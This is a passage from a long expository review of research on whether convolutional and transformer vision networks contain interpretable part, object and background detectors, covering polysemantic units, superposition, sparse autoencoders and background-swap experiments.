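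This also helps to explain why other studies found so many more interpretable filters. When Bau and colleagues showed people a filter's top images from a whole collection, people could interpret about three quarters of the fifth-layer filters. This method judges each filter on the subject it responds to most strongly. Testing class by class is a fairer way to check whether a filter responds to the same thing in every class, but it is more likely to reject a filter that is interpretable only for some classes.

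Two annotators answered all the questions, each taking half of the classes plus one of the other's as a check. On the shared questions, they chose the same one of the five possible answers 79% of the time. Because "no" was by far the most common answer, two people answering at random in the proportions above would agree about 62% of the time, so the actual agreement was a bit less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The broad finding that most pairings show nothing nameable can still hold at this level of agreement, but the difference between 7% and 10% is much less certain.

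The annotators named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't include. Nine were parts of bicycles and bottles, such as spokes, hub and neck, and for several animals they wrote "belly", "back" or "shoulder" where the dataset has only "torso". So testing filters only against the dataset's parts misses some part filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had also left out parts less than about 15 pixels across and those with too few examples.

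### Wheels, legs and paws

Background filters were the most consistent across classes. A filter that fired on the grass behind cows generally fired on grass in images of other outdoor classes too. Some part filters were just as consistent, and fired on the wheels of both cars and bicycles. These part filters fit the definition of a part-level feature well.

The filter that fired on car wheels, cow legs and cat paws can count as a part filter for three classes in the human test, although no single part describes it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say it responds to several kinds of stimulus, possibly because of some higher-order pattern that people don't notice.

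That pattern may have a fairly ordinary explanation. Wheels, legs and paws all touch the ground, and since the researchers cropped every object to fill the frame, all three usually sit near the bottom of the image. The filter might respond to a dark shape that ends at a pale surface. A photograph of a car lying on its roof, with the wheels in the air, would help to separate this from a response to wheels, but the researchers report no such test. Without one, "wheels, legs and paws" describes where the filter fired but doesn't explain why.

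### The filters that affect the answer most

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues called a filter discriminative for a class if ablating it lowered the class score, on average, by more than twice the standard deviation of the falls for all 256 filters. An average of 9 filters per class were discriminative. Across the 16 classes, 105 different filters were discriminative for at least one class.

The figure of 9 depends heavily on the rule. If the effects followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 2.3% of them would exceed two standard deviations on the positive side, and that is already 6 filters out of 256. The evidence that a few filters really do matter more comes from removing them together:

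| Filters set to zero | Average fall in the class score (from 69.2) |
| --- | --- |
| the 9 or so discriminative ones | 48.6 |
| the other 247 or so | 28.8 |

A handful of filters therefore affects the score more than all the rest combined, though the rest still matter. The two falls add up to more than 69.2, so they are not separate shares of the score.

Annotators judged that 40% of these influential filters matched a semantic part, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 30% matched some other concept, mostly a piece of a part or several parts together, and 4% matched background. The annotators found no match for 18%, compared with 78% of all filters. For cats, the influential filters fired mostly on the head, while for horses they fired on the body and legs.

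About 4 of the 9 influential filters for a class match a nameable part, but about 18 filters do so in all. Removing any one of the other 14 makes little difference. Some of them may be duplicates whose loss another filter covers, and others may not matter for that class.

### How the choice of evidence changes the count

Anyone who looks only at the images that activate each filter most strongly will find too many part detectors. Annotators found a matching filter for 59 of PASCAL-Part's 105 parts, but only 34 parts passed the detection test on the same layer of the same network, even though that test allowed combinations of filters and corrected their boxes. The annotators never saw the weaker activations, which count against a filter in the detection test.

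Almost all of the disagreement is in that direction. Of the 34 parts that passed the detection test, the annotators missed only 10. Four of those were animal torsos, which they had given more specific names, and four were views of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, that aren't really parts.

Choosing influential filters inflates the count of part detectors in a different way. About two in five of the filters behind a class score respond to a part, compared with about one in fourteen filters chosen at random for the same class.

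Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that both effects led to the stronger claims in earlier work. The bias towards influential filters plausibly explains the claims of Simonyan and colleagues, whose gradients start from class scores. It fits Zeiler and Fergus less well, because they printed a random selection of filters, but their choice of the nine strongest activations is enough to explain the impression on its own.

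### Blacking out the parts themselves

In a further experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues changed the images instead of the filters. They blacked out one part at a time, using PASCAL-Part's outlines, and measured how far the class score fell. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, windows for buses, and wheels for bicycles. Torsos mattered a lot for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs, perhaps because photographs of pets are often close-ups of the face.

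The size of the fall had a correlation of 0.65 with the part's AP in the detection test. They take this as proof of a common assumption, that the parts which emerge in a network are the ones that help it to recognise objects. Part size gets in the way of that conclusion. Blacking out a larger part removes more of the image, and size had a correlation of 0.87 with the fall and 0.7 with AP. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third quantity gives

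```
(0.65 − 0.87 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.87²) × (1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.12
```

Among parts of equal size, a part's importance would be only weakly correlated, if at all, with how well the filters detect it. The published correlations are rounded, so this correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.2. Bicycle wheels and people's heads, which are small and well detected, may still have filters because they are useful, but the correlation over all 105 parts doesn't establish this as a general rule.

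Blacking out a part also doesn't fully remove it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that the outline stays visible, and that the network may still respond to a blacked-out wheel somewhat as it would to a wheel.

### Later tests on other networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the full detection test on a newer network. The nearest follow-up on convolutional filters is by Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, who used Network Dissection's labelled images and learned a weight for every filter in a layer instead of searching for a set. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the weighted combination outlined a concept at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts. For object parts, about eight filters gave the best outlines. Combinations also did better on average in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, so the need for several filters isn't peculiar to AlexNet. (They computed the overlap only on images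 that contain the concept, so false alarms on other images went unpunished.)

Fong and Vedaldi also looked at lower-ranked images. On many photographs of dogs, the best single dog filter had no overlap with the dog, often because none of its activations reached the threshold. When they picked example images from each tenth of the range of scores above zero, the single filter's regions made sense only near the top of the range, while the combination's regions covered the dog in most of the examples.

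In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) used a looser test to score filters on the animals in PASCAL-Part. They merged the labels into four or five large parts per animal, such as head, torso and legs. For each filter, they found the part it matched best and reported the share of images in which the overlap exceeded 0.2. The average over all filters in the top layer was 0.35 for AlexNet and 0.50 for VGG-16. These averages can't be compared directly with the much lower figure of 7%, because they are shares of images and don't count misplaced activations on images without the part.

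Zhang and colleagues then trained networks with an extra term that rewards each filter for firing in one place, on one class of object. The averages rose to 0.65 for AlexNet and 0.77 for VGG-16. Accuracy fell by about one to three points when the network had to recognise a single animal, but rose slightly when it had to tell several animals apart. Filters can thus be much better part detectors than ordinary training makes them, with little effect on accuracy. They left out residual networks such as ResNet-50 because the shortcuts usually mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

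*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) describes a similar result for a transformer trained without part labels. The transformer passes information between image patches through a small number of learned "registers", and each register came to cover a region that resembles an object part.

Most recent work has moved from convolutional filters to the learned features of transformers. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 local features on CLIP and picked the feature that best matched each labelled part in Part-ImageNet. Their score of 0.89 (out of 1) measures whether the links between features reproduce known relations, such as that wings belong to birds, not how reliably the wing feature finds wings. *AtomEx* (2026) compared groups of transformer features with part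 outlines in pictures of beagles and school buses. The match was 12 to 17 times as strong as with randomly shifted outlines, which rules out chance but doesn't show that any group corresponds to one part.

*Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) reports that the features of DINO, a transformer trained without labels, group the pixels of a part well but blur the borders between neighbouring parts. A patch on the border contains pixels from both sides, and the network mixes them before it computes any feature. A strict overlap test would penalise such features for poor outlines even when they respond to the right part, which is similar to the problem with box sizes.

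The closest modern parallel in method is *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026). It matched sparse-autoencoder features of CLIP and DINOv2 to attributes that people had labelled in photographs of birds, many of which describe parts, such as a striped belly. Groups of up to three features matched the attributes better than single features did, as the combinations of filters had in 2016. But even the groups performed well below a simple classifier trained on the network's full output, so that output contains information about the attributes that individual features only partly capture.

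They also checked whether a matched feature's response changes when only that attribute changes. An image editor altered one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and kept the pose and background. In one common type of autoencoder, the match with the labels kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Gonzalez-Garcia's detection test has no such check, so a filter could pass the test by responding to something that usually appears with the part.

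## Filters that fire on several unrelated things

The part-detection test used close crops of single objects. In a collection of a million photographs, nearly all of which show something else, false alarms can easily outnumber correct responses.

Take an invented lamp filter. Of the 60 photographs that excite it most, 50 show lamps, so its precision is 83%. The whole collection has 1,300 photographs of lamps and about 1.3 million others. At a lower threshold, the filter responds like this:

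| | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lamps | 780 | 520 |
| Everything else | 13,000 | 1,287,000 |

The hit rate, or recall, is 780 / 1,300 = 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 13,000 / 1,300,000 = 1%. But only 780 of the 13,780 photographs the filter fires on, or 5.7%, show lamps. Raising the threshold to the level of the top 60 removes most false alarms, but the filter then misses 1,250 of the 1,300 lamps.

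### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in real networks. They recorded how 233 filters in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, and about 5,000 units in the two fully connected layers above, responded to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Then they compared several scores that researchers had used as evidence that a unit detects an object.

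One was precision, here the largest share of the top 60 images that belong to a single ImageNet category. Another, class-mean selectivity, compares a unit's average activation for one category with its average for all other images:

```
(mean for category − mean for others) / (mean for category + mean for others)
```

A unit that responds nine times as strongly to its top category scores (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. They also computed informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, using the threshold and category that make it largest. At the threshold in the table, the lamp filter's informedness is 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59.

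Many units scored well on the first two measures. In the second fully connected layer, 14 units had a precision above 90%, and 1,487 of 2,239 had a class-mean selectivity above 0.9. But no unit in any of the three layers responded more strongly to every photograph of one category than to any other photograph. The unit that came closest responded more strongly to 8% of the monarch butterfly photographs than to any photograph of something else.

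Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer, which also prefers monarchs, shows how far the scores can diverge:

| Measure | Unit 1199 |
| --- | --- |
| Precision on the top 60 images | 98% |
| Class-mean selectivity | 0.92 |
| Informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of the 1,241 monarchs that reach the top 60 | 5% |
| Share of monarchs that don't activate it at all | 5.8% |
| Share of firings that aren't monarchs, at the best threshold | about 99% |

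(Gale and colleagues call the last figure a false-alarm rate, but it corresponds to the lamp filter's 94.3%, not its 1%. They give it as over 99%, which is slightly too high, since the other figures in the table allow at most 98.7%.)

Much of that 99% comes from the rarity of monarchs, which make up about one photograph in 580. A unit that fired on every monarch and on only 1% of other photographs would still be wrong 85% of the time it fired. Other butterflies can't account for all the false alarms, because this unit has tens of thousands of them and ImageNet's five other butterfly categories hold at most 6,500 training photographs.

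The convolutional filters were less selective. Their class-mean selectivity averaged 0.49, which means they responded about three times as strongly to their top category as to the rest. The second-highest category scored nearly as high, at 0.46. The score is also erratic. One unit in the second fully connected layer scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common category among its top images was "orangutan".

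Gale and colleagues also tested synthetic visualisations. For each unit, an image generator produced 100 pictures that excited it, and five or six people said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 11 of the 256 filters (4.3%) in the fifth convolutional layer, compared with 59% of the output units. For those 11 filters, the name people gave matched the category of the single most exciting photograph about a third of the time, but never the category with the highest class-mean selectivity. One filter's pictures looked like dogs to everybody and its top photograph was a retriever, but its highest class mean was for "monitor". The instructions told people to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the 4.3% excludes filters whose pictures clearly shared a texture such as fur but nothing more.

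### Bus filters that miss the buses

To see whether newer networks do better, Gale and colleagues took filters that Network Dissection had matched to buses and ran them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were of buses. These are the filters with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks:

| Network and training | IoU | Buses in the top 100 | Buses that activate it at all | Other images that do |
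| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 | 99% | 82% |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 0.17 | 27 | 100% | 91% |
| VGG-16, Places | 0.15 | 45 | 99% | 64% |

The first filter has nearly three times the IoU that Network Dissection requires, but none of its top 100 images is labelled as a bus. The VGG-16 filter is clearly sensitive to buses, since 100 random photographs would include 0.3 of them on average, but more than half of its strongest responses are to images with other labels. Some of the images counted as false alarms may contain buses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. For example, a photograph of a bus behind a traffic light counts as a false alarm if its label is "traffic light".

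### How selective a detector has to be

Gale and colleagues conclude from this that networks trained to classify images don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They acknowledge that the conclusion depends on what one calls a detector. They suggest, as a reasonable minimum, that a detector should have some threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The lamp filter fails this test at both of its thresholds, with too many misses at the higher one and too many false alarms at the lower one.

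The conclusion about AlexNet is narrower than it sounds, because the test scored each unit against one label at a time and more than a hundred of ImageNet's categories are breeds of dog. A filter that fired on every dog and nothing else would have low precision for any single breed. The test could therefore have rejected all the dog filters that people had counted in AlexNet. This doesn't account for the results for the monarch unit, or for the bus filters, for which the researchers merged all three bus categories.

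A network can also recognize an object even if no single filter reliably detects it. Suppose it has two lamp filters like the invented one, with independent errors. They fire together on 36% of the lamps and 0.01% of the other photographs, which is 468 lamps and 130 other things, so 78% of the joint firings are correct. The errors of real filters are surely not independent, but a later layer can add up dozens of weak clues. A filter can therefore contribute a lot to a classification without being sufficient for it, which fits the ablation results, in which removing a few filters ruined one category.

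Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argue that many units do deserve the name. Their best case is a family of curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of GoogLeNet. Synthetic images for these units contain curves. Photographs that excite them strongly show curves at the right angle, and those that excite them moderately show less perfect curves. Drawn curves excite them only near that angle, and straight lines hardly excite them at all. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit's response faded as the response of the unit for the next angle grew. The units' incoming weights are arranged along a curve, and later units use their output to detect circles and spirals. Weights set by hand to detect curves behave much like the learned ones.

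That is far more than a handful of top images, and it includes moderate activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues still don't rule out rare or weak responses to something else. They consider a synthetic image and a set of photographs quite a strong argument for a unit they believe detects dog heads in any pose. The monarch unit is a reason to be more careful, because its top 60 photographs would convince almost anyone that it is a monarch detector.

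### Cats, foxes and the fronts of cars

A polysemantic filter responds strongly to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer, which responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Feature Visualization* took it as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues say the unit's synthetic images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, and that these have no subtle feature in common.

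*What are polysemantic neurons*, an online explainer, suggests a way to test whether a neuron that fires on cats and cars is responding to a property they share, such as sleekness. If it were responding to sleekness, it should also fire on snakes and ferrets. The explainer reports that such neurons fire only on cats and cars. This counts against sleekness, but it can't rule out a shared property that nobody has thought of.

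Images that seem unrelated can share a property that a filter responds to. Some early units in GoogLeNet puzzled Olah, Cammarata and colleagues until they noticed that each one responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and smooth, blurry content on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. The top photographs for such a unit could show a bird, a cup and a bicycle, and anyone looking for a common object would call the unit polysemantic. The filter that fired on wheels, legs and paws may be a similar case. A hypothesis precise enough to generate new test images settled the question for the early units. Nobody has proposed one that explains a response to both whiskers and car fronts, so "polysemantic" is the better description of unit 55 for now.

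Polysemantic filters also make it harder to follow what a network does from layer to layer. If a filter with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### More features than filters

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their account, a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across a layer's neurons, and a layer can hold more features than it has neurons if the features' directions overlap slightly. They call this superposition.

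Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to record five features. Draw the two activations as the axes of a graph and point the features at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the layer's state extends in that feature's direction, subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is present, it gets:

```
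feature              1      2      3      4      5
reading           1.00   0.31  −0.81  −0.81   0.31
after correction  0.69      0      0      0      0
```

The answer is right, if a little weak. But if features 1 and 3 are present together, their readings partly cancel and both drop to zero after the correction, while feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.31. The arrangement therefore works only if features seldom occur together, as with cats and car fronts. A neuron that lies along the direction of feature 1 also responds weakly to features 2 and 5, so it is polysemantic.

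Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer neurons than there were features, then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions, but only if they had a rectifier to filter out the interference. This overlapping storage, called superposition, therefore occurs in networks designed to encourage it, but the researchers say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

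Filters may become polysemantic for reasons other than a shortage of neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activations. The rotation test also produces polysemantic mixtures without changing the layer's capacity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two concepts in its title. Unit 55 is good evidence that a filter can have several meanings, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

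### Replacing filters with directions

If features are directions, researchers can try to find the directions and interpret those instead. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large dictionary of them. At one position in a convolutional layer, let x be the list of all the filters' activations. The autoencoder computes

```
f  =  rectify(W(x − b) + c)
x' =  b + f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + f3 × d3 + ...
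```

where each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature at this position, and W, b and c are learned numbers. Training minimises

```
‖x − x'‖² + λ × (f1 + f2 + f3 + ...)
```

The first term penalises errors in the copy of x. The second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder uses few at a time. In the pentagon, feature 2 at strength 1 has coordinates of 0.31 and 0.95. Describing it with the two axes gives a penalty of 0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26, while using a single dictionary entry that points in its direction gives a penalty of 1, so the second term tends to favour the true directions.

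Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this to five early layers of GoogLeNet, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as there were neurons. One neuron that earlier researchers could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex stripe patterns. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, seemed to split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

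In the most careful test, Gorton measured responses to drawn curves of many angles and radii. Some dictionary features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to angles that no single neuron covered.

A neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split less cleanly, into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had failed and trained two more with larger values of λ. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features researchers find depend on the λ they choose.

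Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than counts. To save computing time, the training favoured positions with large activations, because most positions, such as those on backgrounds, produce small ones. This may have left background features underrepresented. The first dictionaries for two of the layers each covered only one branch, the filters of one width. In a later dictionary for all of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely within the branch Gorton had studied there, so the first dictionaries were incomplete. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and also reports features spread across layers, but leaves an automated survey of the whole network for later.

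The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes another approach for convolutional networks, which is to insert extra layers whose channels each have one meaning.

### Whether people find directions easier to read

Colin and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs distributed representations*, tested this on people. They started from 80 neurons in ResNet-50 and collected the 300 images that excited each one most. From the activations of that neuron's whole layer on those images, they extracted ten directions and kept the one that was most often the strongest. (They used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that builds activations from parts that only add up, rather than a sparse autoencoder.)

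Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing gives 50%. In a 2026 revision of the study, with the two sets matched for subject where possible, the results were:

| Network | Neurons | Directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

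Directions were easier to interpret than neurons in both networks. They became easier to interpret in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable trend. The first version of the study also reported that the networks relied more on directions than on neurons, but in the revision, ablation showed no significant difference for ResNet-50 and a slight one for VGG-16.

The task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, which doesn't show that people know what the feature responds to. People can also choose correctly by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images for ResNet-50 with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the feature. People still chose correctly 60% of the time. Elimination may help equally with neurons and directions, in which case it doesn't explain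 the gap between them, but the control didn't compare the two.

### What people still have to judge by eye

An autoencoder returns a numbered list of directions without names, so a person or another model has to look at images for each direction and decide whether they share a theme. Gorton relied mainly on synthetic images and on photographs from ten levels of activation, not just the top one. In a simple two-dimensional model, Zhou, Luo and colleagues showed that examples selected by a fixed cutoff tend to bunch just above it, so a small change in the cutoff can change what a viewer sees.

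Researchers have long wanted a score to replace this judgement. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed one and recommended checking all such scores against large experiments on people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on sparse autoencoders for three vision transformers. For their own score, a language model reads captions of image patches, guesses what a feature responds to and predicts its activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, which averaged between 0.02 and 0.43 depending on the set-up. This score didn't agree with an existing score for whether a feature has one meaning, and neither was closely related to how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. Their check against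 human judgement covered only two features and 16 people.

In transformers, highlighted patches can mislead for another reason. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that a feature can be active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the picture, so top-activating images explain a feature well only if it is localised.

People's confidence is also a poor guide. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues had 377 people study features from six vision transformers and either click where a feature would be active in a new photograph or describe it in words. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they clicked least accurately for those features and agreed least in their descriptions of them.

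## Altering images to separate objects, loose parts, texture and background

A synthetic picture with two eyes above a nose and fur all round looks like a dog. It suggests which things excite the filter, but it doesn't show whether they have to be in those places, so it can't establish that the filter responds to dogs. For example, the picture would score three points with an imaginary filter that gives one point for each eye and one for the nose, wherever they are. It would score the same with a filter that gives those points only if the nose is below and between the eyes.

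```
                        adds up parts    needs the arrangement
dog's face                    3                    3
same parts, shuffled          3                    0
```

The two filters have the same top photographs because dogs in photographs have their noses in the usual place. A picture optimised from noise may not separate the filters either. The first filter would respond to eyes placed anywhere, but if the usual arrangement raises its activation by even 1%, the optimisation tends to find it, much as random starts converged on one placement of stripes that was barely better than the others. A learned image generator would produce the usual arrangement whether or not the filter needed it. Telling the two filters apart requires shuffling the parts and measuring the response.

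### What each kind of filter should do

Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and four invented filters that respond to dogs' heads, whole dogs, fur and grass. They should respond to altered versions of the photograph like this:

| Filter | Head alone, on grey | Dog without its head | Dog cut up and shuffled, lawn intact | Lawn alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part (head) | strong | weak | strong if one piece holds the whole head | weak |
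| Whole object (dog) | weak | reduced | weak | weak |
| Texture (fur) | strong | strong | strong | weak |
| Background (grass) | weak | strong | strong | strong |

No single alteration separates all four. The head filter and the fur filter both respond to a head on its own, because heads are furry, and only removing the head distinguishes them. If the pieces are so small that the cuts run through the head, shuffling breaks up the head as well as the dog, and neither the head filter nor the dog filter responds.

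Neuroscientists apply the same reasoning to single brain cells. *Invariant visual object recognition* describes face-selective neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, that don't respond to a face whose eyes, nose and mouth have been rearranged. Other neurons in the same region respond to eyes or mouths alone.

The table is based on the assumption that an alteration changes only what it is meant to change, which is never quite true. Cutting and pasting leaves sharp edges, and a head on a plain grey background is unlike most training photographs. A filter might therefore respond weakly because the picture is unusual. The better experiments include a control image that is equally unusual.

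### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built such a control into a test of whole networks. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, cut the objects out and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one set of images the new background came from another picture of the same class, and in another set it came from a class chosen at random. Both sets have the same pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a background of the right class helps. These are the results for ResNet-50, where guessing would give 11%:

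| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained only on the nine classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

For the ImageNet network, the gap was 6 points. Without the control, the full 20-point drop from 96.2% to 76.3% would seem to be due to the background, but most of it also occurs with a background of the right class. Across all the networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes alone. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why training on ImageNet gave a smaller gap, since neither its finer categories nor its larger number of images seemed to account for it.

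In the same paper, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because the search could try one background after another until one worked. The most deceptive insect background fooled a network on about half of the objects that weren't insects.

Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35% of images require their background. They counted an image if the network classified the full photograph correctly but got the object wrong on a random background. Pasting the object onto a new background must itself cause some of those errors. In other cases the new background may have led the network to a wrong class, which doesn't mean that it needed the original background. The 35% is therefore probably too high.

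Training a network on objects with random backgrounds raised its accuracy on such images by 17 points, and the network could do little better than guess when shown only a background. So networks learn to rely on backgrounds from photographs in which particular objects tend to appear in particular surroundings, and training on different photographs can remove most of that reliance.

The newest study of this kind, *How Far Is Too Far?*, grades how poorly a background matches an object instead of only comparing matching and random backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used software to paint the objects out of 1,137 ImageNet photographs and inserted objects from about 900 classes into the empty scenes. For each pairing, they measured the distance between the inserted object's class and the scene's original class, using the weights for those classes in ten trained classifiers. In all 35 models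 they tested, both convolutional networks and transformers, accuracy fell as the distance grew, dropping 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant.

The models scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects shown against a plain background than on the original photographs. When the object was removed and only the scene remained, six representative models still identified the missing object 13% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one.

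The scale comes from classifiers, so the test risks some circularity. Bersch and colleagues repeated it with distances from networks trained without labels, and accuracy still fell. Distances based on word meanings gave different curves. In a minority of scenes, more often ones that people had built or furnished, the trend reversed, and objects were easier to recognise the less they belonged.

### Asking people whether a feature is on the object

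Background swaps show that networks use surroundings, but they don't identify the filters responsible. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started from individual features and asked people where in the images each feature lay. The features were the 2,048 neurons just before the output of a ResNet-50, each averaging one feature map. The network had undergone adversarial training (training on images altered to fool it), which tends to make pictures of a network's features easier to read.

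For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five features with the highest value of

```
(average activation on images the network assigns to the class)
        × (weight from the feature to the class score)
```

Five workers then judged each of the 1,160 pairs of class and feature. They saw the five images from the class that most activated the feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the images altered to raise the activation. They said whether the feature was on the main object, on a separate object or in the background. Each kind of picture helped in some cases. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

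The majority placed 160 features, or 14%, outside the main object. Singla and Feizi call these spurious, meaning that they tend to occur with the object but aren't part of it. They found at least one for 93 of the 232 classes. For three classes, "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The 14% isn't comparable with the 3% of AlexNet's filters that annotators had matched to background, because Singla and Feizi's count includes separate objects, such as the fingers in pictures of "band aid", and covers only the features that contribute most to a class.

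To check that five images were enough, they took the 65 training images with the highest activations in the class and showed new workers the top five and bottom five of these. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups. This is better evidence than five images alone, but it still covers only the top 5% of one class.

Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps as masks to add mild random noise to the regions of one feature at a time, and recorded how far a network's accuracy fell. They chose noise over blacking the regions out, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had done with object parts, because a black patch is itself unlike the training photographs.

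Their clearest case is "drake", the male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Adding noise to a spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to a region of the bird, such as the head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6. Larger regions receive more noise in total, but the researchers found similar trends when they made the total about equal.

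In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object. This count uses the pair of features with the largest difference in each class, so it will be higher than a count based on averages. Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

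In this test, people judged features of the adversarially trained network, but the noisy images were given to ordinary networks. The drake result is good evidence that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on water, but it doesn't show that this network has a filter that responds to water.

### Recognition without arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019) directly challenged the belief that networks assemble objects from parts. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, they changed ResNet-50 so that no filter could cover more than a small square of the image. The resulting networks, called BagNets, compute a score for every class from each square separately and average the scores over the image. The arrangement of parts can affect the answer only within a single square, so five separate wheels would give more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph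 of a bicycle.

With squares 33 pixels wide, the right label was among the network's five best guesses 87.6% of the time. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. The highest-scoring squares show that the network recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of something greenish, a cue that works because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

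BagNets show that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using the arrangement of distant parts. Ordinary networks may not work this way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities between them and BagNets. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves which filters fire together but discards where they fire. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. However, the algorithm preserves the kind of statistics that a network like VGG-16 computes, which gives the network an advantage over people. The algorithm also doesn't work for ResNets.

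They also covered several distant patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effects of covering each one alone added up to nearly the effect of covering them all. This suggests that distant parts contributed almost independently. In deeper networks, the parts interacted more.

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) reports an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. Shuffling the positions within a layer's feature maps, while keeping all the activations at each position together, damaged classification a great deal in the first layer and less and less in higher ones. In the upper layers, classification seems to depend more on which filters fire than on where they fire.

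### A cat with elephant skin

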